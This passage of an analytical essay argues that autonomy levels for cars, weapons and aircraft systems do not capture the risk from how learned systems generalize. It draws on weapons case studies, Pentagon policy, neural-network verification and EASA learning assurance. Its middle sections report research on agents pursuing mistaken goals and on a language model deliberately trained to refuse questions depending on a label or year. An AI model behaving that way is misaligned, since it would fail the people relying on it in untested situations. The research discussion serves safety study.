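The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a different approach with *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems* (ALFUS), which a working group began developing in 2003. ALFUS uses three scales instead of one: mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from people. Mission complexity includes the number of subtasks and the coordination they need. Environmental complexity includes terrain, obstacles, weather and enemy activity. Independence from people includes how often an operator has to help and how much work that involves.

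Unlike the directive's classes, these scores distinguish a robot that crosses an empty parking lot alone from one that crosses a crowded market alone. On scales from 0 to 10, the parking-lot robot might score 2 for mission, 1 for environment and 9 for independence, while the market robot might score 4, 9 and 9. A scale that measured only independence from humans would give both robots a 9.

The environmental score measures difficulty, however, and a learned system can fail in an easy place that is unlike its training data. If developers trained a robot's vision network only in crowded markets, the network might misread the bare white floor of an empty warehouse. The warehouse scores much lower for environmental complexity, but it could be more dangerous for this robot than the market.

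To capture the difference, evaluators would need to compare the places where the robot works with those in its training data, but ALFUS has no scale for this. Like the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues, its three scores do not always give a single ranking. Researchers have since proposed multi-score profiles for AI agents too.

### Autonomous weapons with and without learning

The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, searches an area for enemy radar signals and dives into the source. Just Security notes that it was arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, because no operator picks the individual radar. Yet it is a good example of fixed-rule automation. It compares the signals it receives with descriptions people have stored in it, so an engineer can work out in advance which signals will trigger an attack. But nobody can be sure what will be next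 to the radar, and the Harpy cannot detect whether a school is there.

Russia's V2U attack drone is also autonomous by this definition, if reports about it are correct. Russia began using it in February 2025, according to Just Security, and Ukrainian intelligence said it can operate without a radio link. It reportedly uses AI to recognize, select and attack targets. If its recognition software is a trained network, as is usual for this kind of task, the drone's mistakes will be harder to predict than the Harpy's. It might mistake a burned-out vehicle for a working one, or a bus for a military truck, and its developers could not find every such case by reading its code.

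The Harpy and the V2U are in the same class but need different tests. For the Harpy, testers should check the list of signals and find out who else uses similar radars. For the V2U, they should test across many vehicles, seasons, angles and kinds of damage, and repeat the tests after each retraining.

It is unclear how autonomous the V2U is. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, calls the drone "fully autonomous" but also says that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a single platform. Both statements can be true if end-to-end autonomy is a higher standard. CSIS uses the term for a machine that receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon only has to select and engage targets.

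### The Patriot shootdowns

Written rules can also fail in situations their authors did not anticipate. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, one destroyed a British Tornado and killed both of its crew after the software classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. On April 2, after the system reported a ballistic missile, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

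British investigators concluded that the Patriot's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because they had to cover many types from around the world. The Tornado's flight path matched those criteria, its electronic identification signal had probably failed, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Defense Science Board later cited research on the Patriot when it warned that platforms with greater autonomy had created new ways to fail, some of which had led to friendly-fire deaths.

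Patriot's class under the directive depends on its mode. It is semi-autonomous when an operator must approve each launch, and an operator-supervised autonomous weapon when it can fire by itself while operators watch. Under the 2023 text, either mode would be exempt from senior review when defending a base against missiles. The exemption for supervised weapons covers only attacks on equipment, but that limit applies to what the military intends to hit, and the software could still mistake a plane with two people aboard for a missile.

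The deaths are therefore evidence against treating the exempt classes as low in risk, but not that learned weapons are more dangerous than others, since people had written the Patriot's criteria. An engineer could have compared those criteria with the flight paths of friendly aircraft and found the overlap. A learned classifier would have no written criteria to compare, so testers would have to discover any overlap by trying many flight paths.

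### When the class depends on how people use the weapon

The American company Anduril makes two attack drones, the Altius 600 and 700, which can recognize and track targets and coordinate with each other. Just Security reports that Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", someone who supervises the drone and can intervene. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision to attack. So the Altius, which could plausibly be an autonomous weapon, reportedly operates as a semi-autonomous one.

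This exposes an ambiguity in the definitions, because a weapon is autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets, while whether it is semi-autonomous depends on what its makers or users intend. The review rules partly resolve this by requiring senior review for a weapon with both kinds of mode. A weapon without an autonomous mode is exempt even if a software update could add one, though commanders need approval to make such a change. Knowing the drone's category does little to show how well it recognizes targets, because it may use the same recognition software in both modes.

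In Libya, outsiders could not establish which autonomy class a weapon belonged to. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the possible use of the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters. According to Just Security, some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous there because it reportedly attacked with no data link to an operator. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that an operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

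A drone that attacks without a data link can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on whether an operator or the drone chose the target. If an operator chose a particular truck before the link failed and the drone went on to hit it, the drone was semi-autonomous. The flight and the wreckage could look identical if the drone had chosen the truck itself. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, the drones could carry on after losing their signal, but operators had selected the final targets on their screens. To classify the Kargu-2's attacks, investigators would need its mission records or software settings. To assess its reliability, they would need much more, such as images of what it attacked and what it passed over.

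### The limits of a specific target group

A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, so the size of the group is important. The Department of Defense's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks, or flotilla of ships. A general class, such as all tanks of one model, does not count. But the directive does not specify how close together the members must be or how long a selection remains valid.

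Just Security illustrates the problem with the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks. Reconnaissance aircraft spotted the formation 20 minutes earlier, and a commander approved the attack. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, the commander's approval to attack a specific group has become permission to hunt for a type of vehicle.

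The change also makes errors more likely. A tank traveling at 40 kilometers per hour covers about 13 kilometers in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of roughly 560 square kilometers. Suppose there are two civilian vehicles per square kilometer and the network mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. The expected number of misidentified civilian vehicles is 0.002 if the drones search only the square kilometer where the tanks were, and about 1.1 if they search the whole circle. The system may still be classified as semi-autonomous, and its software is the same, but the expected number of mistakes is about 560 times as high.

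For a weapon that uses a trained network, even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes the same error rate everywhere. The larger area may include farms, factories and villages unlike anything in the training data. A tighter definition of the target group would therefore reduce the danger by limiting both the number and the variety of objects the network has to classify.

### The revision ordered in 2026

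President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5, 2026. It ordered the Pentagon to produce a new version of the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. News and web searches up to December 5, 2026 found no published revision, but the Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it.

The military is moving ahead with autonomous weapons. On November 30, officials set deadlines for creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command would bring the services' separate drone programs under one headquarters and reach its first operational stage by October 2027.

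NSPM-11 requires the national security agencies to use AI that is designed to be robust, which it defines as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This definition is directly relevant to generalization, and it is more demanding than testing an AI within its defined uses. The memorandum does not set a minimum level of performance or specify which unfamiliar conditions to test. It separately ordered defense and intelligence officials to submit standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days, and those methods could supply these details.

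The 2023 text of the existing directive defines weapons that attack without further human action, sets out how officials can approve them, and contains no general ban on them. Public statements about the directive have not always matched that text. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator had always been "in the loop" when the military used autonomous capabilities.

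The meaning of these terms also affects software suppliers, because a contract that bars the use of their models in fully autonomous weapons is only as clear as the definition of such weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts that early in 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract restrictions that kept its models out of fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

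Congress may write part of the policy into law. The Senate's defense bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS points out that the bill does not define those levels. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to give Congress details of its AI safety tests. For weapons that use machine learning, these reports could be more useful than the rule about judgment, because they would show where the weapons went wrong.

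### Widening the definition or tightening it

Analysts disagree about how the Pentagon should revise its definitions. CSIS wants to extend the term "autonomous weapon system" to software that directs other weapons. Such software can combine information from many sensors, choose targets, and decide which drone should strike and when. It can therefore "select and engage" targets in the directive's sense, even though people usually picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile. CSIS would include any agent, in a munition or in software, that can do this without further human intervention. It argues that if the definition covers only the drone, the rules on testing and accountability will not apply to the software that decides to kill.

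CSIS supports its case with the war in Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions and a battlefield management system called Delta connects them. CSIS's main aim is for the United States to build its own version quickly and learn how it behaves in exercises, not to restrain such software.

The proposal would close a gap for foundation models and other learned software. Suppose a model reads intelligence reports, proposes 200 targets in an hour and sends each approved one to a simple missile that flies to fixed coordinates. The missile needs little autonomy. The risk comes from the model, which may misread an unfamiliar document or rely on an old one. Errors in the information behind a strike can be deadly even when no autonomous weapon is involved. NOTUS reports that early in the 2026 war in Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labeled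 as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data.

But the wider definition would have less effect than it first appears. If a person approves each of the 200 targets, the model and the missile together form a semi-autonomous weapon, which is exempt from senior review. They would still have to pass the directive's tests, which would be an improvement. The approval may not mean much, though, since a person who has 18 seconds for each target can verify very little about it. A very wide definition could also cover software that only schedules flights or sorts reports, if its output eventually contributes to an attack.

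Just Security recommends keeping the current terms and making them more precise. It calls for the Pentagon to define the limits of a specific target group and state which class particular weapons belong to. It also calls for the revision to cover AI that proposes plans to commanders, so it disagrees with CSIS more about how much to change than about whether targeting software matters.

Tighter terms would be easier to apply, and limiting the time and area of a search would reduce errors by any kind of recognition software. But these changes would not distinguish the Harpy from the V2U, and neither would the CSIS definition, because both proposals sort weapons by who or what selects the target. To treat the two drones differently, the Pentagon would have to ask how each one recognizes a target and what evidence there is that it will do so where it hasn't been tested. The directive's testing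 rules already cover some of these questions, and the Pentagon could use the answers to decide which weapons need senior review.

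## Why the same level can hide different risks

The Harpy and the V2U are in the same class of weapon, though engineers can predict the Harpy's targets far better than the V2U's. Waymo's taxis stayed at Level 4 through an update that led them to drive past school buses. Both cases fit a general argument:

1. Autonomy levels sort systems by function allocation, the division of a task between person and machine.
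2. The risk from generalization depends on how a system's behavior extends to situations nobody tested.
3. Two systems with the same function allocation can differ without limit in how their behavior extends.
4. Therefore, a level alone does not determine the risk from generalization.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. It allows the level of autonomy to affect the risk, as long as something else does too.

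### What a level includes

Most of these scales describe almost nothing except function allocation. Level 5 for cars is an exception, because it sets no limits on driving conditions and so includes a claim about unfamiliar situations. But that claim describes what the manufacturer intended, not how the car performs.

A level can also be indirect evidence of competence, because manufacturers typically assign it using what they learned in development and testing. A careful company would hesitate to call a feature Level 4 if it kept failing on the test track. The strength of this evidence depends on the company, however, and the Uber prototype that struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 was also Level 4.

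The premise about generalization is close to true by definition, but the risk depends on other things as well. Splitting up the earlier formula for expected harm shows what they are:

expected harm per use from untested situations = w × q × (1 − r) × s

Here *w* is the share of use that falls outside the tested conditions, *q* is the probability that the system fails there, *r* is the share of those failures that a person catches in time, and *s* is the average harm from the failures that nobody catches in time. A level mostly describes *r*, because it specifies whether a person is watching. An operational design domain (ODD) can reduce *w*. The argument therefore depends on whether *q* can vary widely among systems at the same level.

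### Inspecting a rule and testing a network

Engineers can often work out what a written rule will do with inputs that nobody has tried. The rule-based lane keeper steers by δ = −(k₁e + k₂θ), where e is the car's distance from the middle of the lane in meters and θ is the angle between its heading and the road's in radians. Suppose k₁ is 0.05, k₂ is 0.5, and the software steers only while the car is within 1 meter of the middle of the lane and its heading is within 0.1 radians of the road's. The largest possible steering angle is then 0.05 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. This limit holds for every combination of distance and angle in that range, including combinations no car has ever been in.

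The calculation assumes that the software measured the distance correctly, and the measurement would be wrong if the software classified a tar seam as a stripe. But engineers can also inspect the written rule the software uses to identify stripes.

A neural network has no such formula to read, but developers can use a verification program, which takes a range of inputs and calculates limits on the network's possible outputs across that range. If the limits are too loose to be conclusive, the program splits the range into smaller pieces and tries again. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest for these programs. It describes research on verifying traditionally designed systems as successful, but says that verifying neural networks "remains an open problem".

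The contest shows how narrow the proofs often are. In one task, a program must prove that a network's answer stays the same however the color values in a small photograph change, as long as none changes by more than 1/255, a single step of brightness. The task's two networks have only about 70,000 adjustable numbers each, because its organizers shrank a common design that is hard to verify. They classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test photographs correctly. The largest network in the whole contest has 138 million adjustable numbers, and large language models commonly have a thousand times as many.

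Even with faster programs, the main difficulty would remain. A proof about one photograph covers only images almost identical to it, and nothing in the training recordings is almost identical to the mirrored back of a milk tanker. To prove that a network recognizes every vehicle, however shiny, engineers would need a precise definition of which images contain a vehicle, and developers train networks for this job because nobody has one.

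Small networks with few inputs are easier to check. One in the contest, which detects possible collisions, has five inputs and 13,000 adjustable numbers. Others predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, and some of the proofs must show that the prediction stays within certain limits whenever the inputs stay within theirs. Such a proof resembles the calculation for the lane keeper's formula. How much engineers can establish without trials therefore depends on the system's size, whether they can define correct behavior, and whether the system learned its behavior.

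### Why the difference can have no limit

A toy example shows why tests alone cannot settle what a function does elsewhere. Suppose developers try an unknown function at x = 1, 2 and 3, and each time it gives the right answer, which is x itself. The function might be f(x) = x. It might also be

g(x) = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for any number c, because the added product is zero at all three tested points. At x = 4, f gives 4 and g gives 4 + 6c. If c is 1, the answer is 10, and if c is 1,000, it is 6,004. Testing more points adds factors to the product but still leaves c free.

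If developers knew that the function was a straight line, two points would be enough to identify it. The lane keeper's written rule gives them this kind of knowledge. A network's design also favors some functions over others, but usually nobody can state exactly which ones.

A lane keeper's risk is limited, because its failure probability cannot exceed 100 percent and its steering motor can turn the wheels only so far. But one system's failure rate in untested situations can still be any number of times another's. The algebra shows only that such differences are possible, and experiments are needed to find out whether training produces them in practice.

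### The coin at the end of the course

In the best-known experiment, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it earns more reward. The agents received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The computer generated a new course each time but always put the coin at the far right.

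The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the course, but it generally ran past the coin. Its skill carried over to the new courses without the intended goal. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not favor the goal the researchers wanted.

How often an agent gets the coin can make this failure look like partial success. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way picked up the moved coin on 59.13 percent of courses, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The standard agent did not turn toward coins it had missed, and it apparently collected most of the others because they were in its way.

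Langosco and colleagues argue that this kind of failure can be worse than incompetence. An agent that loses its skill in a new setting can cause accidents, but one that keeps its skill can use it to reach very bad outcomes.

Agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test when it had been placed randomly on just 2 percent of training courses. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the coin's position varied only within the last fifth of the course during training, and the agent still went for it wherever it was placed in the test.

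These results are good evidence for the disputed premise. Two agents can share 98 percent of their training conditions, do about equally well on ordinary courses and play without any human help, yet do different things when the coin moves. The researchers could fix the problem easily because they already knew that the coin's position was what mattered. Developers of a driving system or an AI agent don't have a list of everything that happened to stay constant in their data.

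### Where the research stands

The later paper *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why ordinary training permits a wrong goal. It considers a mouse that should find cheese in a maze, where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. Suppose each maze is worth between 0 and 1 points and the cheese is elsewhere in a share α of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 point in each of those mazes and nothing in the others, so its average score is at most α below the best possible.

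Training rarely reaches the best possible score. If it stops within some margin ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can produce a mouse that runs to the corner and ignores the cheese. With a margin of 2 percent, for example, this could happen even though the cheese was away from the corner in 1 percent of mazes. The proof shows only that this can happen. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reaches a similar result for any training that is ambiguous between two substantially different goals.

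In the team's experiments with ordinary training, the mouse pursued the wrong goal in two of three tasks until about 10 percent of the training mazes distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. In the third task, about 1 percent was enough. A developer therefore cannot rely on any fixed share of unusual examples.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy, in which a second program keeps selecting the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. In theory, this rules out large failures of this kind in any maze the program can select, provided the reward is correct there. The remedy helped in most of their tests but sometimes failed. In the most complex task, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible scores badly.

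Researchers have also begun to predict how an agent will generalize. Brown and Young (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained 298 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colors in mazes, some with one goal and some with two goals in succession. They then tested each agent in mazes with pairs of objects, 276 pairs in all. Nothing in the training determined which object an agent should choose, but by scoring each object based on some of an agent's choices, Brown and Young could predict which object it would prefer in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs.

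The agents' training history explained much of the pattern. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, even when the new goal shared no features with the old one. A simple model of training, with 57 parameters shared across all the agents, predicted their preferences fairly well. A version fitted only to agents trained in one stage also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two.

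This is encouraging because it suggests that behavior in untested situations has a structure people can discover. It also weakens the case for reading "without limit" to mean that a trained system might do anything. But the mazes were simple, all the agents used the same kind of network and training method, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once.

It is hard to carry a prediction from one system to another. Brown and Young trained networks to find objects in mazes, as Langosco and colleagues had done earlier with similar kinds of networks. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally influenced the agents more than color did. Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time, following color instead of shape.

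Language models can also succeed in training and behave differently elsewhere. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, gave a small model multiple-choice questions that were identical except for a label, A or B. They first taught the model to respond as either Alice, who answers A questions and refuses B questions, or Bob, who does the reverse. At that stage, the model used each character about half the time.

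The team then rewarded correct answers only on A questions. Accuracy on those rose from 40 to 63 percent, while accuracy on the same questions with the B label fell from 40 percent to zero. Training on B questions had the opposite effect. Both models started from the same model and divided work with their users in the same way, but each failed completely on questions with the label the other was trained on.

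In another version, the team labeled the questions with years. They trained the model on questions labeled 2025 and then on questions labeled 2026, and it still refused every question labeled 2027. Updating a model with recent tasks may therefore do little to prepare it for the next change.

Barzdukas and colleagues planted these behaviors deliberately, so their results show that the behaviors are possible but not how common they are in commercial models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a less artificial sign of the problem. An agent that had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal succeeded every time, but objects that looked like goals and had no function still influenced its behavior. One suggested explanation is that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Training on a narrow task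 can also change a model's behavior on unrelated tasks, as in emergent misalignment.

### A million trials without a failure

A simple calculation shows how much an excellent test record can leave out. Suppose a system completes 1 million independent trials without a failure. A trial might be one delivery, one kilometer or one request to an AI agent. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a record is

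(1 − p)^1,000,000

The chance of seeing no failures in a million trials drops to 5 percent when the failure rate *p* is about 3 in a million. The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in a million. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3/*n*.

The limit applies only to situations like those in the trials. Suppose 0.1 percent of real use lies outside the tested conditions, and the system fails in 5 percent of those cases. They add

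0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005

or 50 failures per million uses, about 17 times the limit that the testers calculated. Nobody has changed the division of work between person and machine, so the level is the same in the test and in use.

The mistake is in the choice of trials, not in the statistics. The system passed every trial only because the testers left out unusual conditions. If they had drawn their million trials at random from real use, about 1,000 would have fallen outside the usual conditions, and about 50 of those would have failed.

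Both percentages are invented, and a system might do much better or worse. In the table, unfamiliar situations stay at 0.1 percent of use, and only the failure rate in them changes.

| Failure rate outside the tested conditions | Added failures per million uses | Compared with the limit of 3 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | One-thirtieth |
| 0.3% | 3 | Equal |
| 5% | 50 | About 17 times |
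| 50% | 500 | About 167 times |

Four systems with these failure rates could have the same autonomy level and the same perfect test record, but the worst would add 5,000 times as many failures as the best.

The calculation also shows that testing in unfamiliar conditions would be more useful than running more ordinary trials. A second million ordinary trials without a failure would lower the limit from 3 to 1.5 per million but provide no information about the unfamiliar cases. Just 1,000 trials without a failure in unfamiliar conditions would show, with the same confidence, that the failure rate there is below about 0.3 percent, so these cases would add at most 3 failures per million overall. But testers would first have to know what the unfamiliar conditions are, and they would probably have already tested any they knew about.

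### Levels were never meant to measure risk

Defenders of levels can reply that nobody claimed the levels predict risk, since SAE International presents them as a vocabulary. Criticizing them for failing to do so would be like complaining that a shirt's size doesn't predict how long the shirt will last.

German law uses levels to determine which act applies, but does not treat a level as proof of safety. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), Germany passed one act for Level 3 vehicles in 2017 and another for Level 4 in 2021. A separate regulation demands evidence of safety, including test cases suitable for showing that an autonomous vehicle is safer than vehicles with human drivers. The review criticizes other passages that seem to demand no hazard at all, which no vehicle could achieve.

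The reply is right about the standard, but it supports the argument's conclusion that levels do not measure risk. If so, a regulator needs another way to find out how a system behaves in untested situations. The argument therefore counts against rules that rely only on the level, such as California's permit exemption for Level 2 cars and the Pentagon's review exemption for semi-autonomous weapons.

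The ODD often keeps systems out of unfamiliar situations, but it misses those that nobody thought to exclude, like the mirrored tanker. If new limits removed half the unfamiliar use in the calculation, the added failures would fall from 50 to 25 per million, and the remaining 25 would come from such cases.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Fixed rules also fail outside the assumptions of the people who wrote them, and the Boeing 737 MAX is a deadly example. Albright (2019), a pilot, explains that the plane's larger engines could make it unstable in some rare conditions. To address this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air.

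In October 2018, a faulty reading from one such sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of Lion Air Flight 610 off the coast of Java. The crew could not recover from the dive, and all 189 people on board died, according to a summary of the Indonesian investigators' final report by AIN (2019), an aviation news service. Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) adds that the airline had installed an improperly calibrated replacement sensor. In March 2019, the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, another 737 MAX, killed 157 people.

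The MCAS software followed its written rule in a situation its designers had not properly considered. In line with official guidance, they had assumed that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer (AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). MCAS also repeated its command. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) reports that investigators concluded Boeing and the regulators had not adequately considered the likelihood that a crew would lose control. The investigators also blamed the airline's maintenance and the pilots.

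This case shows that a written rule, like learned behavior, can be dangerous, and that people may fail to inspect a rule even when they can. The US aviation regulator's review of the plane (FAA, 2022) lists three safety issues with MCAS: it relied on one sensor, it issued repeated commands after resetting, and it had too much power over the plane's trim, the setting that holds the nose up or down. An engineer could have found all three by reading the rule and asking what would happen if the sensor stayed wrong. Reviewers also had a written standard to check MCAS against, because the House Transportation Committee found that it did not meet its own design requirements.

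If Boeing had instead trained a network to adjust the trim, engineers could not have pointed to a line of code that turned one bad reading into a dive. A good test program would still have fed the network false readings in a simulator, but each result would have applied only to the readings and flight conditions tested. The difference between written and learned behavior is therefore one of degree, though for large systems it can be very great.

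The 737 MAX also supports the argument about levels. MCAS would have had the same function allocation whether it read one sensor or two, since in both cases the computer moves the trim without the pilots' approval. Classifying the system by who does what would therefore have missed its most important fault, the reliance on one sensor, even though the system was made entirely of written rules.

### When nobody is there to catch the error

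Higher levels do increase people's exposure to errors, which is the best reason to keep levels in safety rules. Suppose an attentive driver would catch 80 percent of the 50 added failures per million uses, so that only 10 get through. Removing the driver would let all 50 through, making the harm five times as large.

The effect of removing the driver depends on how well the system generalizes. If the system fails in 0.01 percent of unfamiliar situations, removing the driver adds 0.08 uncaught failures per million. If it fails in 5 percent, removing the driver adds 40. In this example, the same change of level adds 500 times as many uncaught failures for one system as for the other. A regulator who considered only the level would miss this difference, and considering only the test results would leave out the failures that a driver catches.

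*Applying MambaAttention, TabPFN, and TabTransformers to Classify SAE Automation Levels in Crashes* (2025) cites findings that vehicles at Level 3 and above have significantly fewer crashes than conventional vehicles, except in conditions such as dusk or complex turns. This is probably because companies remove the driver only after putting much more work into the software and restricting where it can be used. If so, the level correlates with competence, but a company could give the same level to a car without doing that work. The exceptions also suggest that vehicles in this group can be safer than human drivers in some conditions but not in others.

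### What survives of the argument

The conclusion holds despite all these objections, but two of the claims supporting it need rewording. Levels are defined mainly by function allocation, but sometimes by other factors too. Systems at the same level should be compared by how much anyone can establish about their behavior in untried situations, not simply by whether that behavior was written or learned. People can establish this by reading a system's rules, by proof or by well-chosen tests. Written rules usually make this much easier, although the engineers still have to do the work.

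On this version of the argument, a level is sometimes nearly enough to describe a system's risk. An airport shuttle on an enclosed track meets few situations that its engineers have not tested, so *w* is close to zero and *q* hardly matters. A level also works reasonably well where a failure can do little damage, as with a robot vacuum cleaner alone in an apartment.

A level is least informative about systems that people use for open-ended work. When someone gives an AI agent a new kind of task every day, a growing share of its use falls outside the tested conditions, and the developer may retrain the model before anyone has measured how often it fails there. The agent's level does not show that failure rate, whether the agent needs approval for every action or for none. Aviation authorities have begun to ask for evidence on this point for systems built with machine learning, an approach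 they call learning assurance.

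## Aviation and medical rules that treat learned systems separately

Learning assurance is a method for collecting evidence that a trained network will work on inputs that were not in its training data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed it for companies that want to use machine learning in aircraft, air traffic control and other aviation systems. EASA published its first guidance in 2021 and a second edition, Issue 02, in March 2024. Rule-based software that authorities already know how to certify stays under the older rules, so a company has to establish whether its system learned its behavior to determine which duties apply.

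The older rules depend on engineers deriving each detailed requirement from a broader one, until every piece of the design has a documented purpose. According to the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, training breaks these links. Engineers can point to the line of code that sounds a warning below a certain altitude, but they can't trace a learned system's ability to recognize a runway to a particular weight.

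### Levels for the person, duties for the network

EASA also has levels, which it based on the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues.

| Level | What the AI does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather or analyze information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the person choose an action | Full |
| 2A | Carries out actions under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Makes some decisions itself and shares out tasks with the person as conditions change | Partial |
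| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can step in after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None |

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 for AI that analyzes information without dealing directly with a user or affecting a decision.

A system's level is the highest it can reach and stays the same throughout a flight. This avoids the Defense Science Board's objection that a vehicle changes levels during a mission, but only because it ignores those changes.

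EASA's AI levels, like the car industry's levels, describe how work is divided between a person and the system. EASA also uses a separate assurance level, based on how much harm a failure could do, and the two together determine how many of the learning assurance duties apply and how strictly. In the earlier formula for harm from untested situations, the AI level concerns the share of failures that a person catches, and the assurance level concerns the harm from the rest. Learning assurance mostly addresses how often the network fails in those situations, which no autonomy level includes.

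Under Issue 02, EASA also will not yet accept learned components that need one of the two highest assurance levels, because nobody has worked out how to meet some of the hardest requirements.

### A runway detector, step by step

Suppose a company builds a camera system that uses a neural network to outline the runway during an approach. This example is invented and is simpler than the real landing guidance system that EASA studied with the company Daedalean.

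A system that only draws the runway's outline on the pilot's display is Level 1A. It is Level 1B if it recommends landing or going around, and Level 2A if it steers an automatic landing that the pilot can override at any time. The same network could do all three jobs, and if it mistakes a canal for a runway, it would make that error at every level.

The company first describes the conditions in which the whole system will work, such as runway type, weather and time of day. It then writes a more detailed operational design domain (ODD) for the network, which can include things that matter to a camera but hardly appear in a pilot's manual, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. EASA's version of the ODD can therefore distinguish some scenes that would be identical under a car maker's list of road type, weather and speed.

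Next, before collecting any images, the company must specify how accurate the data must be, how people will label them and how well they must cover the ODD. It must be able to trace every image to its source. It then divides the images into a training set, a validation set for choosing among trained networks, and a test set, which may not share any images with the other two. A careful company would go further and keep whole airports out of training, because two different frames from the same landing show almost the same thing.

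EASA suggests checking for gaps by dividing the ODD into boxes and counting the images in each. Six ranges of distance, five of visibility, four of sun angle and three runway surfaces make 360 boxes. A collection of 36,000 images would average 100 per box but might have none of a wet concrete runway in low sun, which the count would show before anyone flew. The count would miss the lack of canals, because the background is not one of the four properties, and EASA acknowledges that nobody can list every possible background.

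After training, the company tests whether small disturbances, such as sensor noise, change the network's answers. It also tests the network with snow and fog, images from outside the ODD, and "adversarial" images altered to cause mistakes. It then freezes the network, converts it to run on the aircraft's computer, and checks how the conversion affected its behavior.

Once the system is in service, the company must also monitor whether the system is still within its operational design domain (ODD) and how well it performs, detect data unlike the data it was designed for, and record what happens for investigators. Even a good detector for unfamiliar data might fail to flag the canal if the whole image looks like an ordinary approach.

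### What a generalization bound can promise

EASA also asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which are limits on how much worse the network could perform in use than in development. Statistical learning theory offers several. One that EASA gives is:

gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *d* (the VC dimension) measures how many different patterns this type of model can fit, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. Suppose *d* is 100,000, the company has 1 million training images, and it sets *δ* at 5 percent. The gap is then less than 55 percentage points. If the network is wrong on 1 percent of its training images, the formula guarantees only that it will be wrong on fewer than 56 percent of new ones. Lowering the limit on the gap to 1 percentage point would take about 12 billion images.

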